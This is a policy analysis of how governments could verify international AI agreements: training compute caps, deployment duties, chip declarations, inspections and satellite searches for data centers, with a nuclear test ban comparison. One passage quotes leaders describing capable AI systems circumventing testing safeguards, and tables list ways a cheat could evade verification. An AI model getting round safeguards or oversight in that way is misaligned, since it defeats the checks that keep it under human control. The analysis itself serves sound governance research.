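# Verifying AI deployment duties and limits on frontier training in international agreements

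## Training limits, deployment duties and the states that would bear them

An international agreement on artificial intelligence can restrict the training of the most capable models, the use of finished models, or both. How well the governments that sign it can verify each other's compliance depends a good deal on which stage it restricts.

Training produces a model. The organisation that does it, called the developer, runs very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs are good. Frontier training is training at or near the largest scale of the day, and it uses thousands of specialised AI chips or more for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to compute replies to requests. A single reply takes very little computing, but a company with many millions of users can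 need as much hardware for inference as for training.

Deployment is a looser term for putting a model to use. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and gives others access to it, and is often also the developer. A bank that builds the model into its customer service is a deployer. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter without a provider.

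Proposals for verified limits tend to start with chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Chips, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied. Large clusters of them are conspicuous, and inspectors can measure what they can do. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Frontier developers also depend on chips, and the computing work that goes into training, or "compute", has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is therefore the one input to AI that outsiders can count. However, counting chips does not show how they are being used, and the same chip can train a model one month and serve customers the next.

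### A cap on training and a duty on use

Training limits are usually set in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty under which states would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also puts the ban at 10^24, and would require approval and monitoring of each training run between 10^22 and 10^24.

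An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 10^24 operations take about 23,000 chip-days, which is a little over three weeks for a thousand chips or about four years for sixteen. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of at most sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10^22 operations, the point where the duty to seek approval begins, in roughly two weeks. Small hidden clusters are therefore not much of a threat to the ban itself, but they could evade the approval rule fairly easily.

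Both caps are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in early 2025, took around 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Their proposal would leave existing models in service but stop the training of new ones at that scale. Miotti's draft is stricter because it requires each state to prohibit the "deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold as well as their development. Under that wording, keeping a copy of such a system's weights on a hard drive would be a breach, even in a country that has never had a large data center.

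One possible deployment duty is to stop people from using a model for cyberattacks. A provider would carry it out by identifying its customers, training the model to refuse requests for attack code, and closing accounts that show signs of an intrusion in progress. These measures leave nothing for an inspector to count, and a criminal and a security tester may send the same request. Even after an attack, it can be hard to tell whether a model was involved. In November 2026, after an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham could say only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools and that investigations were still under way, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

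Scher and colleagues focused their agreement on training with this difficulty in mind. They write that once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, controls would have to cover inference as well, and those controls would be more invasive, so they want to stop before that point. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued ten months later, leaders described capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities". Such behavior is well short of catastrophe, but a cap on future training does nothing about models already in use.

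### What verification is

Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another is keeping an agreed rule. It normally begins with a declaration. Suppose a state declares a data center with 20,000 AI chips and reports that all of them serve customers. Inspectors count the chips and compare the site's electricity records with what inference would need. They find 19,400 chips and three weeks in which the power draw looked more like training. Somebody then has to judge whether the discrepancies reflect broken hardware and an odd month, or a hidden training run. The measurements cannot determine how large a gap counts as a breach, how long the state has to explain itself, or who decides.

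Drafters have given these steps unequal attention. In Miotti's treaty, each state reports the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware and accepts that the procedure must allow others to verify the declared sites and detect undeclared ones. The treaty leaves the international verification agency, and the protocol for letting independent evaluators into a country, to later negotiation. For judging compliance, it provides little more than a requirement that states consult one another when they disagree. Scher and colleagues have a technical body coordinate verification, but they also allow the United States and China to satisfy themselves independently, which in practice probably means that each judges the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

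Enforcement, meaning what other states do after they find a breach, is a separate problem from verification. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leave open stronger means of disrupting a forbidden project. They also point out that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. If a state expels the inspectors and openly starts a banned training run, verification has still worked, because other states know about the breach.

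Verifying compliance with a rule also doesn't show whether the rule makes anyone safer. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that trend held, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Developers could then comply with a fixed cap, and inspectors could confirm it, while still training the dangerous models the cap was meant to prevent. Conversely, providers' efforts to block cyberattacks might prevent many of them even though no foreign government could confirm that the providers were trying.

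### Who owes the duty

Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the training and deploying. This difference matters less than it might seem for a training cap, because inspectors look at the same chips whether a state breaks the cap through a government laboratory or by failing to stop a private one.

The gap is wider for deployment duties. A government can show its treaty partners a statute, a regulator with staff and powers, a record of inspections and some penalties, but it cannot show that every provider under its law blocked every attack. Under Miotti's draft, any entity that develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that it follows the appropriate safeguards, and the state undertakes to make it do so. The company answers to the state, and the state answers to the other states, which mostly see its supervision and seldom the company's conduct.

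International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct, and drafters would have to choose between them. Under an obligation of result, a state would be in breach if a single AI-assisted attack from its territory succeeded, and few governments seem likely to sign that. An obligation of conduct requires only reasonable diligence, so an attack would be weak evidence of a breach, and the dispute would be about whether the state's supervision was adequate. Most deployment duties would presumably be obligations of conduct, and a state could then comply on paper by having a regulator that never finds a violation.

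States also differ in what they have to supervise. An AI-developing state has frontier training taking place on its territory or under its law. A host state has large AI data centers on its territory, whoever owns them. In an AI-deploying state, people use AI models but nobody trains frontier models. A role-based scheme would assign obligations according to these roles.

A state can have more than one of these roles. The United States develops and hosts, and duties on use would apply there too because its banks and hospitals use models. Australia has no frontier models of its own but has 160 data centers, with 90 more in development, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026. That count covers data centers in general, but if some of them hold large numbers of AI chips, Australia both hosts and deploys. A training run can also have two developing states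 if a company under one country's law rents a data center in another. The UN board's scientists warn that developers could rent capacity abroad to get around checks that depend on where the hardware is.

At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether a frontier lab should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether the government should hold a "kill switch" to shut off the lab's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that she said yes to both and wanted the power to cut off access to be a condition of sale. In such a case, the damage is in Barbados, a foreign company has the records of what the agent did, and the chips may be in a third country.

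Scher and colleagues in 2025 called the United States and China the centers of most frontier development. Which countries count as developing states depends on the training threshold. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, both of which train large general-purpose models. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, both countries would probably count as developing states. If only the very largest runs matter, perhaps neither would.

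The Lowy Institute's article adds that states that do not develop frontier AI could verify compliance. A verifier with its own laboratories might inspect them leniently, or use inspections to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no such incentive, but the article concedes that its alliance with the United States would make Beijing unlikely to regard it as neutral.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

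As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement sets a limit on AI training that outsiders verify. Governments have instead produced declarations and proposals, most of them in the preceding three months.

In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier models. They asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It does not list the United States or China. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and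 11 AI leaders.

Developers that signed the Paris Call commit to disclosing known risks and having mechanisms to shut down models within their control. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories list verification among their urgent priorities, but the text sets no numerical limits and gives inspectors no right of entry. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, which seems a fair description of the text.

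At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, and support to help every country implement the measures. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Verifying a risk means finding out what a model can do, which is different from verifying that a state has kept a promise.

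Britain made its proposal on 30 November. Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". It has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and bad actors do not get the technology. The Prime Minister's Office promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

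None of these texts divides duties among states by role. The Paris Call comes closest in wording. Its signatories affirm accountability for all actors "based on their role in this ecosystem", but the roles it describes are those of policy makers and developers. Miotti gives every state party the same obligations. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China special powers as the first members of an executive council, but hold everyone to the same limits. Judging by these documents, the role-based scheme is still under discussion, and no group of states has adopted it.

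States would have different roles in practice even under a treaty with the same rules for all of them. Under Miotti's draft, for example, Barbados could comply with the ban on large training runs by doing nothing, but its existing officials would still have to prohibit the use of every model above 10^24 operations on its territory and supervise the use of those between 10^21 and 10^24.

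## Turning each obligation into something that can be checked

If Barbados neglected its duty under Miotti's draft to supervise the use of AI models, other states would need evidence to show it. Drafters should therefore first restate each duty as a claim that evidence could contradict. Evidence could not contradict a claim like "This government takes AI misuse seriously," but a record of one larger run would disprove "No company here trained a model with more than 10^24 operations last year."

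*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls an agreement verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it would leave evidence that could reach the Verifier. The Verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the Prover is the party that must show it complies. Promises that are only about intentions or beliefs fail this test.

Numerical limits make obligations much easier to check. Scher and colleagues defend their training thresholds partly by arguing that numerical caps prevent disputes over what qualitative wording means, and they cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the displacement of warships. The same article of their draft also requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, which is harder to check. Evidence could show that the run took place, but to prove a breach of the reporting clause, the Verifier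 would also have to show that the state knew about it. A drafter could avoid this problem by counting the reporting deadline from when the data center's logs first recorded the run, regardless of who knew about it.

Duties on use take more work to make checkable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns broad goals into rules on models, data and code. A duty to reduce the risks of deployment becomes a duty to filter certain inputs and run checks on outputs. An order to stop deploying a model becomes a ban on generating new output with it. But a provider can meet the filtering duty even if its filter misses an attack the treaty was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues accept that technical rules may miss the policy goal, and suggest cautious thresholds that governments revisit as they learn more.

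### Five questions for any duty

Once a duty is written as a claim about something observable, a drafter can ask what the Verifier counts, what evidence a breach leaves, who holds that evidence, how small a harmful breach can be, and what the check reveals about the Prover. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, asks similar questions about a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, and also considers when the check happens. An audit after training can establish that a banned run took place, but only once the model already exists.

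Some traces are open to anyone. For example, a foreign government can test a public chatbot without permission. Baker and colleagues give several reasons why this would be of limited use. Public tests don't reveal private deployments, such as a disinformation operation with its own servers. A dishonest provider might recognize the tester and give it more acceptable answers. A model's behavior doesn't show how its developer trained it. Most of the useful evidence is in private hands: data center operators have the chips, developers have the training records, providers have the prompts, and victims may be the only ones who know about the damage.

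The size of a harmful breach matters because every method of checking stops working below some scale of violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls this scale the "enforcement breaking point." Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The thousand chips that could break Scher and colleagues' ban within a month would need only a tenth of that power, so other methods would have to find them.

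Misuse can be far smaller than that. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, according to a common rule of thumb that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate. A model with 70 billion parameters could then produce 100 million tokens with 1.4 × 10^19 operations, which would take one H100 about eight hours at half its peak speed. Real services are less efficient and frontier models are larger, but even at a hundredth of that efficiency, one chip would finish in about a month. Baker and colleagues analyze only thousands of chips running for several months. They concede that it isn't clear a frontier model has to run at that scale to be dangerous, and that a Prover could hide small deployments within the margin of error of power sensors.

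Negotiations often fail over what a check would expose. The access that lets a Verifier judge compliance can also show it things it could use against the Prover, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have offered as a reason arms control is so rare. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to count warheads also learn how well the base is defended. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his personal security to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to look into civilian biotechnology companies and their trade secrets.

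The trade-off is milder when the information is not very sensitive, when the check reveals little beyond what it is meant to establish, or when the Verifier's intelligence services already know most of it. Declaring how many chips a company owns is therefore less risky than declaring what they compute, since the second declaration may include model weights and algorithms. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Engineers are working on ways to test a model without showing it to the tester, which would ease the trade-off for AI. Daley is less hopeful about technical progress in general, because better analysis also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data.

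### Proving that something did not happen

Baker and colleagues distinguish positive rules, which require a party to do something, from negative rules, which forbid something. For example, a provider's promise to answer customers with the model they paid for, and not a cheaper one, is a positive rule, so the Verifier only needs to confirm that the work took place as declared.

To verify a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, the Verifier has to show that no such run took place. An honest record of one permitted run can't show this, because the forbidden run may have happened on other chips, or on the same chips a month later. The Verifier has to establish that the declared work is accurately described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A Prover who wants to cheat will pick whichever of these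 checks is easiest to defeat, so the arrangement is about as strong as the weakest check.

This is why negative rules need a full account of all relevant chips, especially when the cap is low. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their work. The remaining capacity, equal to 5,000 chips, could reach a cap of 10^24 operations in under five days. To make a hidden run take at least a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 63 chips, or more than 99.9% of the total. They could miss far more chips under a cap of 10^26, which the same 5,000 chips would need about fifteen months to reach.

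At least the task has an end. Harack and colleagues observe that the stock of chips is finite, so every chip whose work inspectors can explain leaves less capacity for a secret project. (Secret chip production would spoil the sum, though a country that puts its engineers and money into known factories has less of both for hidden ones.)

Some negative rules require less checking. If a treaty only limits how many chips a state may own, the Verifier doesn't need to know how they are used and only has to look for undeclared clusters. If it forbids certain kinds of training, inspectors don't need to check the details of inference, as long as they can establish which chips were used for training.

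Many duties on providers can be verified only by showing that something did not happen. Confirming that a provider screens every request, for example, means showing that no request bypassed the filter, which takes an account of everything the provider's chips did. Even a complete account would not reveal whether someone was running a copy of the model on hardware outside the scheme. Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on inference depend on strict control of the hardware and perhaps of the models too. Strict control of a model is no longer possible once its weights are public.

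### Why deployment is generally harder

Harack and colleagues judge that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development, and give four reasons. People use models in many settings and on many kinds of equipment. Checking how models are used requires more private or security-sensitive information than checking how they are trained. A small amount of use may be enough to cause serious harm. Most existing methods of proving that a given model produced a given answer take many times longer than producing the answer.

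Their example of the first difficulty is a search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose two people ask a model to look for weaknesses in the same banking program. One works for the bank and will fix whatever turns up, and the other plans to break in. The requests and replies could be identical, so neither the model nor an inspector with a perfect record of both exchanges could tell them apart. The cases differ in who asked, whether the bank had agreed, and what happened afterwards, and the data center holds none of that information. States could limit such requests to accredited users, such as security companies, which would mean checking identity instead of judging purpose. Defenders without accreditation would lose access, and an accredited user could still turn criminal or have its password stolen.

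Storing usage data raises privacy problems because prompts may contain medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds only around 0.01% to the cost of processing the data. To address privacy, they suggest keeping data for only a few days, letting large customers hold their own logs, or exempting small customers from storage. Exempting small customers makes sense if the concern is a large violation, which would require an implausible number of them to collude, but much less sense if the concern is a single attacker, who would be a small customer.

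Harm can come from a few exchanges, so the Verifier would want to examine most of them, but checking is slow, so it can examine only some. Harack and colleagues suggest a random sample, which the Verifier picks after the provider has committed to its records and can no longer alter them unnoticed. This is a reasonable check on providers, since a few hundred exchanges would probably reveal that a provider had switched off a required filter for all its customers. It is a poor check on users, however. If an attack takes ten requests and the Verifier samples 1% of traffic, the sample will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

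Faster methods may eventually remove the fourth difficulty, but better measurements of computation will not reveal what a customer intends. Deployment rules are generally harder to verify than training rules, but there are many exceptions. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data center inference verifiable, including a rule that only models which passed their training checks may run. Some training rules are also very hard to verify. Baker and colleagues expect that a rule covering 90% of a model's training data could be verified, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could slip in a small forbidden portion. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model through further training, uses so little computation that it escapes most chip-based checks. The difficulty of verifying a rule seems to depend more on the scale of the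 activity and the importance of its context than on whether it happens during training or deployment.

### Five duties compared

The table applies the five questions to duties a treaty might contain. The chip figures assume H100s running at half their peak speed and use the thresholds Scher and colleagues propose.

| Duty | What the Verifier counts | Trace of a breach | Who holds the trace | Smallest harmful breach | What the check exposes |
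|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Operations in each run | Chips, power use, training records | Data center operator, developer | About 23,000 chip-days (10^24 operations) | Size and location of sites, perhaps training methods |
| Approval before training | Runs above the threshold, matched to approvals | A run with no approval, or one that departs from its approved plan | Developer, data center operator, approving body | About 230 chip-days (10^22 operations) | Training plan, including data and algorithms |
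| Access control | Users and copies of the model, matched to a permitted list | Log-in records, an unlisted copy of the weights | Provider, or whoever has the copy | One unauthorised user or one stolen copy | Customers' identities, security arrangements |
| Misuse prevention | Required safeguards in operation, harmful requests answered | Prompts and replies, damage to a victim | Provider and victim, or only the attacker and victim if the model runs privately | Possibly a few replies | Customers' prompts, weaknesses in the safeguards |
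| Incident reporting | Incidents above a set severity, and days until the report | An incident that comes to light with no matching report | Provider or deployer, their staff, sometimes the victim | One serious incident | Unrepaired weaknesses, commercial embarrassment |

A training cap is the easiest obligation to check, because the evidence is physical and a breach is large. Misuse prevention is the hardest, because the smallest harmful breach could take thousands of times less computation than one chip-day, and the best evidence is private conversations that may not show what the customer was trying to do.

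Requiring approval before training is demanding for both developers and inspectors. In the strictest version, which Harack and colleagues call greenlighting, the chips stay locked until an authority has examined the training plan and issued a license for it. This answers Daley's worry about timing, because the check happens before a violation can occur. But the developer has to submit its data and algorithms for examination, and would presumably insist on a secure facility where no rival could read them. The approval threshold is also a hundred times lower than the ban's, so inspectors have to account for chips that they could otherwise ignore.

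Incident reporting is hard to verify because an outsider can't tell a missing report from a year without incidents. The Verifier learns of a breach only when the incident comes to light some other way, such as through an employee or a victim. Defining which incidents count would at least make clear whether a report was due.

Drafters have so far concentrated on the upper part of the table. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four include approval before training. Two would require companies that rent out computing to check who their customers are, which controls access to chips more than to finished models. Their categories do not include misuse prevention or incident reporting, partly because they chose to study agreements that rely on hardware.

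### How much doubt to accept

Answering the five questions will not produce certainty. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told Congress in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", while arguing that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles could be verified well enough. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a Verifier might find sufficient. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of a state's chips and ask how worrying the other 20% would be. They say this depends on the political reasons for the agreement. It also depends on the duty. If training runs were capped at 10^24 operations, a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned run on the uncovered fifth in little more than a day. The same coverage would be useful for a duty to install safeguards against careless use, though determined attackers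 would use the uncovered chips.

Governments also need to agree in advance how to respond to an ambiguous finding. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that begins with a request for clarification and continues with a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the suspect chips and partial penalties. These steps let a Verifier accept more doubt at the outset, because it can act on a suspicion without denouncing the treaty.

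When the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests, they could not agree on how much doubt to accept. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors. The Americans had also calculated that testing in a huge underground cavity might weaken the seismic signal a hundredfold or more. Soviet delegates dismissed this finding as an attempt to prevent agreement. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the American proposal of 1960 implied about 20 inspections a year. The 1961 draft allowed 12 to 20, depending on the number of unidentified events. By early 1963 President Kennedy had come down to seven, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three.

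Daley describes both final numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The record supports that reading. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes disagreement within Kennedy's administration over how many inspections were necessary, while Khrushchev held that more than three would amount to spying. Soviet officials left two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four, but Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American official reported that the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov rejected any scientific basis for the number and maintained that each country's own instruments were enough.

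Some participants saw five inspections as the natural compromise. According to the National Academies, apparently neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by offering three. Agreeing on five probably wouldn't have produced a treaty anyway, since the two sides also disagreed about how an inspection would work and how many unmanned seismic stations to install. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three, saying that the West would use inspections for espionage.

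The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side thought it could detect with its own equipment. It still allowed underground tests, and American officials began preparing higher-yield ones the same month, according to the State Department summary.

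## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centers

The governments that signed the 1963 treaty could watch for forbidden tests with their own instruments. A government checking a training cap this way would see large buildings with a lot of cooling equipment, but not the chips inside. The Verifier therefore compares the chips and sites a state declares with factory records, visits the declared sites, and searches for undeclared ones.

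How accurate a chip count must be depends on how many chips a prohibited training run needs. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher than the threshold for the ban Scher and colleagues propose. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and averages 40% of that over a long run, does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run at the cap would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, so 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days. If a state has a million chips and inspectors miss 3% of them, the 30,000 missed chips are enough for the run.

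These assumptions favour the inspectors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. With 8-bit arithmetic and the same utilisation, about 14,500 chips would be enough.

### Ten ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting a banned training run or data center and suggests how a cheat might defeat each one. A state can use the first five in the table without the other side's permission; arms control specialists call these national technical means. The next three require the other side to let inspectors in, and the last two require chipmakers to build something into the hardware.

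| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large sites, cooling equipment, heat | None | Build underground, pump heat into a lake or the sea |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows about | A safe way for insiders to make contact | Secrecy, very small teams |
| Energy monitoring | More power use than the declared chips need | Grid data from intelligence, or agreed meters | Put the data center inside a power plant |
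| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites can hold | Trade records | Make chips at home, use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Reports from banks | Shell companies |
| Data center inspections | Number and type of chips, tampering | Entry to the site | Hide hardware, falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes | Entry to the factory | Hidden production |
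| Developer inspections | Unapproved code or training | Staff, documents, perhaps code | Train in an organisation that isn't registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Chips that have left their declared site | Rules for chipmakers | Alter the chip, fake its location |
| Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, such as linking too many chips | Rules for chipmakers | Alter the chip's built-in software, spread the training out |

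Wasil and colleagues drew the list from earlier treaties, published work and informal interviews, and did not test any of the methods on AI. They expect several imperfect methods to cover one another's gaps, which works well when the gaps are unrelated. But a data center buried beside a power plant would escape both satellites and electricity records, so checking the records as well as the satellite images would help the Verifier very little in that case.

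### Declaring the stock

A useful declaration would list each chip's type, serial number, owner and location. The state needs legal power to make owners report this information, but nobody has to admit foreign inspectors. Any undeclared chip found later is evidence of a breach, whatever the chip was for. However, a state that intends to cheat will leave chips out of its declaration, and finding them requires other methods.

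The worldwide total is uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as two or more. Only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or waiting to be installed. A declaration that covered only working data centers would leave out this capacity, which is more than a hundred times what the example run needs.

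Concentrated ownership should make reporting easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, in China. Those shares of the 2025 total are roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. The example run would need 0.2% of the American capacity or about 1.5% of the Chinese capacity.

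However, companies don't always keep their chips in their own country. An American company may own chips in Malaysia and rent them to a customer in another country. Unless the treaty specifies which state reports them, two states might declare the same chips, or none might.

Outsiders can't correct these declarations with any precision. For most of its estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that span about a factor of two. It also ignores retirements, since old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. That is reasonable for estimating the world total, but a treaty would have to track retirements, because a state could report 30,000 working chips as scrap. Inspectors would need to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least see the remains.

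### Tracing chips from the factory

A Verifier can avoid relying on the declaration by tracking chips from where they are made. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend this over hoping to detect secret data centers, which they expect to be hard to find. They also expect improvements in distributed training to let many sites work as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, has only a few firms. (Aaron Scher also led the later proposal for a ban at 10^24.)

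Inspectors could also check reported chip numbers against supplies of the components. Epoch AI tracks advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins the pieces of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, which stores data beside the processor. A high-end AI chip needs all three. If TSMC's customers bought enough memory for a million chips but reported only 900,000, inspectors could ask about the other 100,000. They would need sales and production records, and probably access to the factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines (which print circuits onto wafers) would put an upper limit on its output.

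Tracing works only for chips from factories the inspectors know about. Huawei makes AI chips in China, though Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Still, if Nvidia shipped 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 400,000, nearly fourteen times the number needed in the example. Factory records also don't show where the millions of chips sold before the agreement are now, so somebody would have to locate them once, at the start.

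Inspectors then have to keep track of the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method, counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to make sure none leave, and a high-tech one, having each chip report its own location. For the second, a server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever answered is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow this down to a general area.

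A location report can be faked if someone extracts the secret digital key that a chip uses to sign its replies. They can put the key in a small device at the declared site and ship the chip abroad, and the replies will look the same. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably can't protect their keys from a well-funded state, so they expect location reports to need better hardware first. Inspectors with cameras could start at once, but a state has to let them in.

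### Inspecting the declared sites

Visits to declared sites are the best-understood part of the system. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year to count warheads and check bombers and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors match chip serial numbers to the declaration in much the same way. They also consider stationing inspectors permanently at some sites and allowing short-notice visits when a state suspects a violation.

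Inspectors can test a random sample of a site's declared chips rather than examining every one. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, and the inspectors choose serial numbers at random and make each of those chips run a test calculation. If 3% of the declared chips are missing or fake, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.3% are, the sample has to be about 1,000 for the same chance. Testing that many might take a team a few days, and it would reveal little about what the chips normally do.

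Testing that the chips run matters because a dummy server with the right label would pass a simple count. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two colleagues diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to China in 2024 and 2025. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security institute BISI, reports the allegation that they passed audits with false documents and dummy equipment.

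A declared site may also contain undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans. In a data center, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, and note that data centers already have security cameras. With the building's plans, a random sample and cameras on the loading bay, inspectors could probably count the chips at a declared site with an error well under 1%. Most of the remaining error would then come from chips at undeclared sites.

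### Searching for undeclared sites

The search for hidden sites usually starts with satellite images. Epoch AI, which has the most detailed public method, looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories. Its analysts count the fans on the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers draw and how many chips that power could support.

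Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It used seven cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha to estimate the building's power at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates from different kinds of evidence put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts. In Wisconsin, however, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building, which they recognised as impossible for its size.

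That is accurate enough to find a site but much too rough to count its chips. The Abilene site has about a million H100-equivalents, so an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the estimate anywhere between about 700,000 and 1.4 million. The difference between those two figures is many times the number of chips the example run would use.

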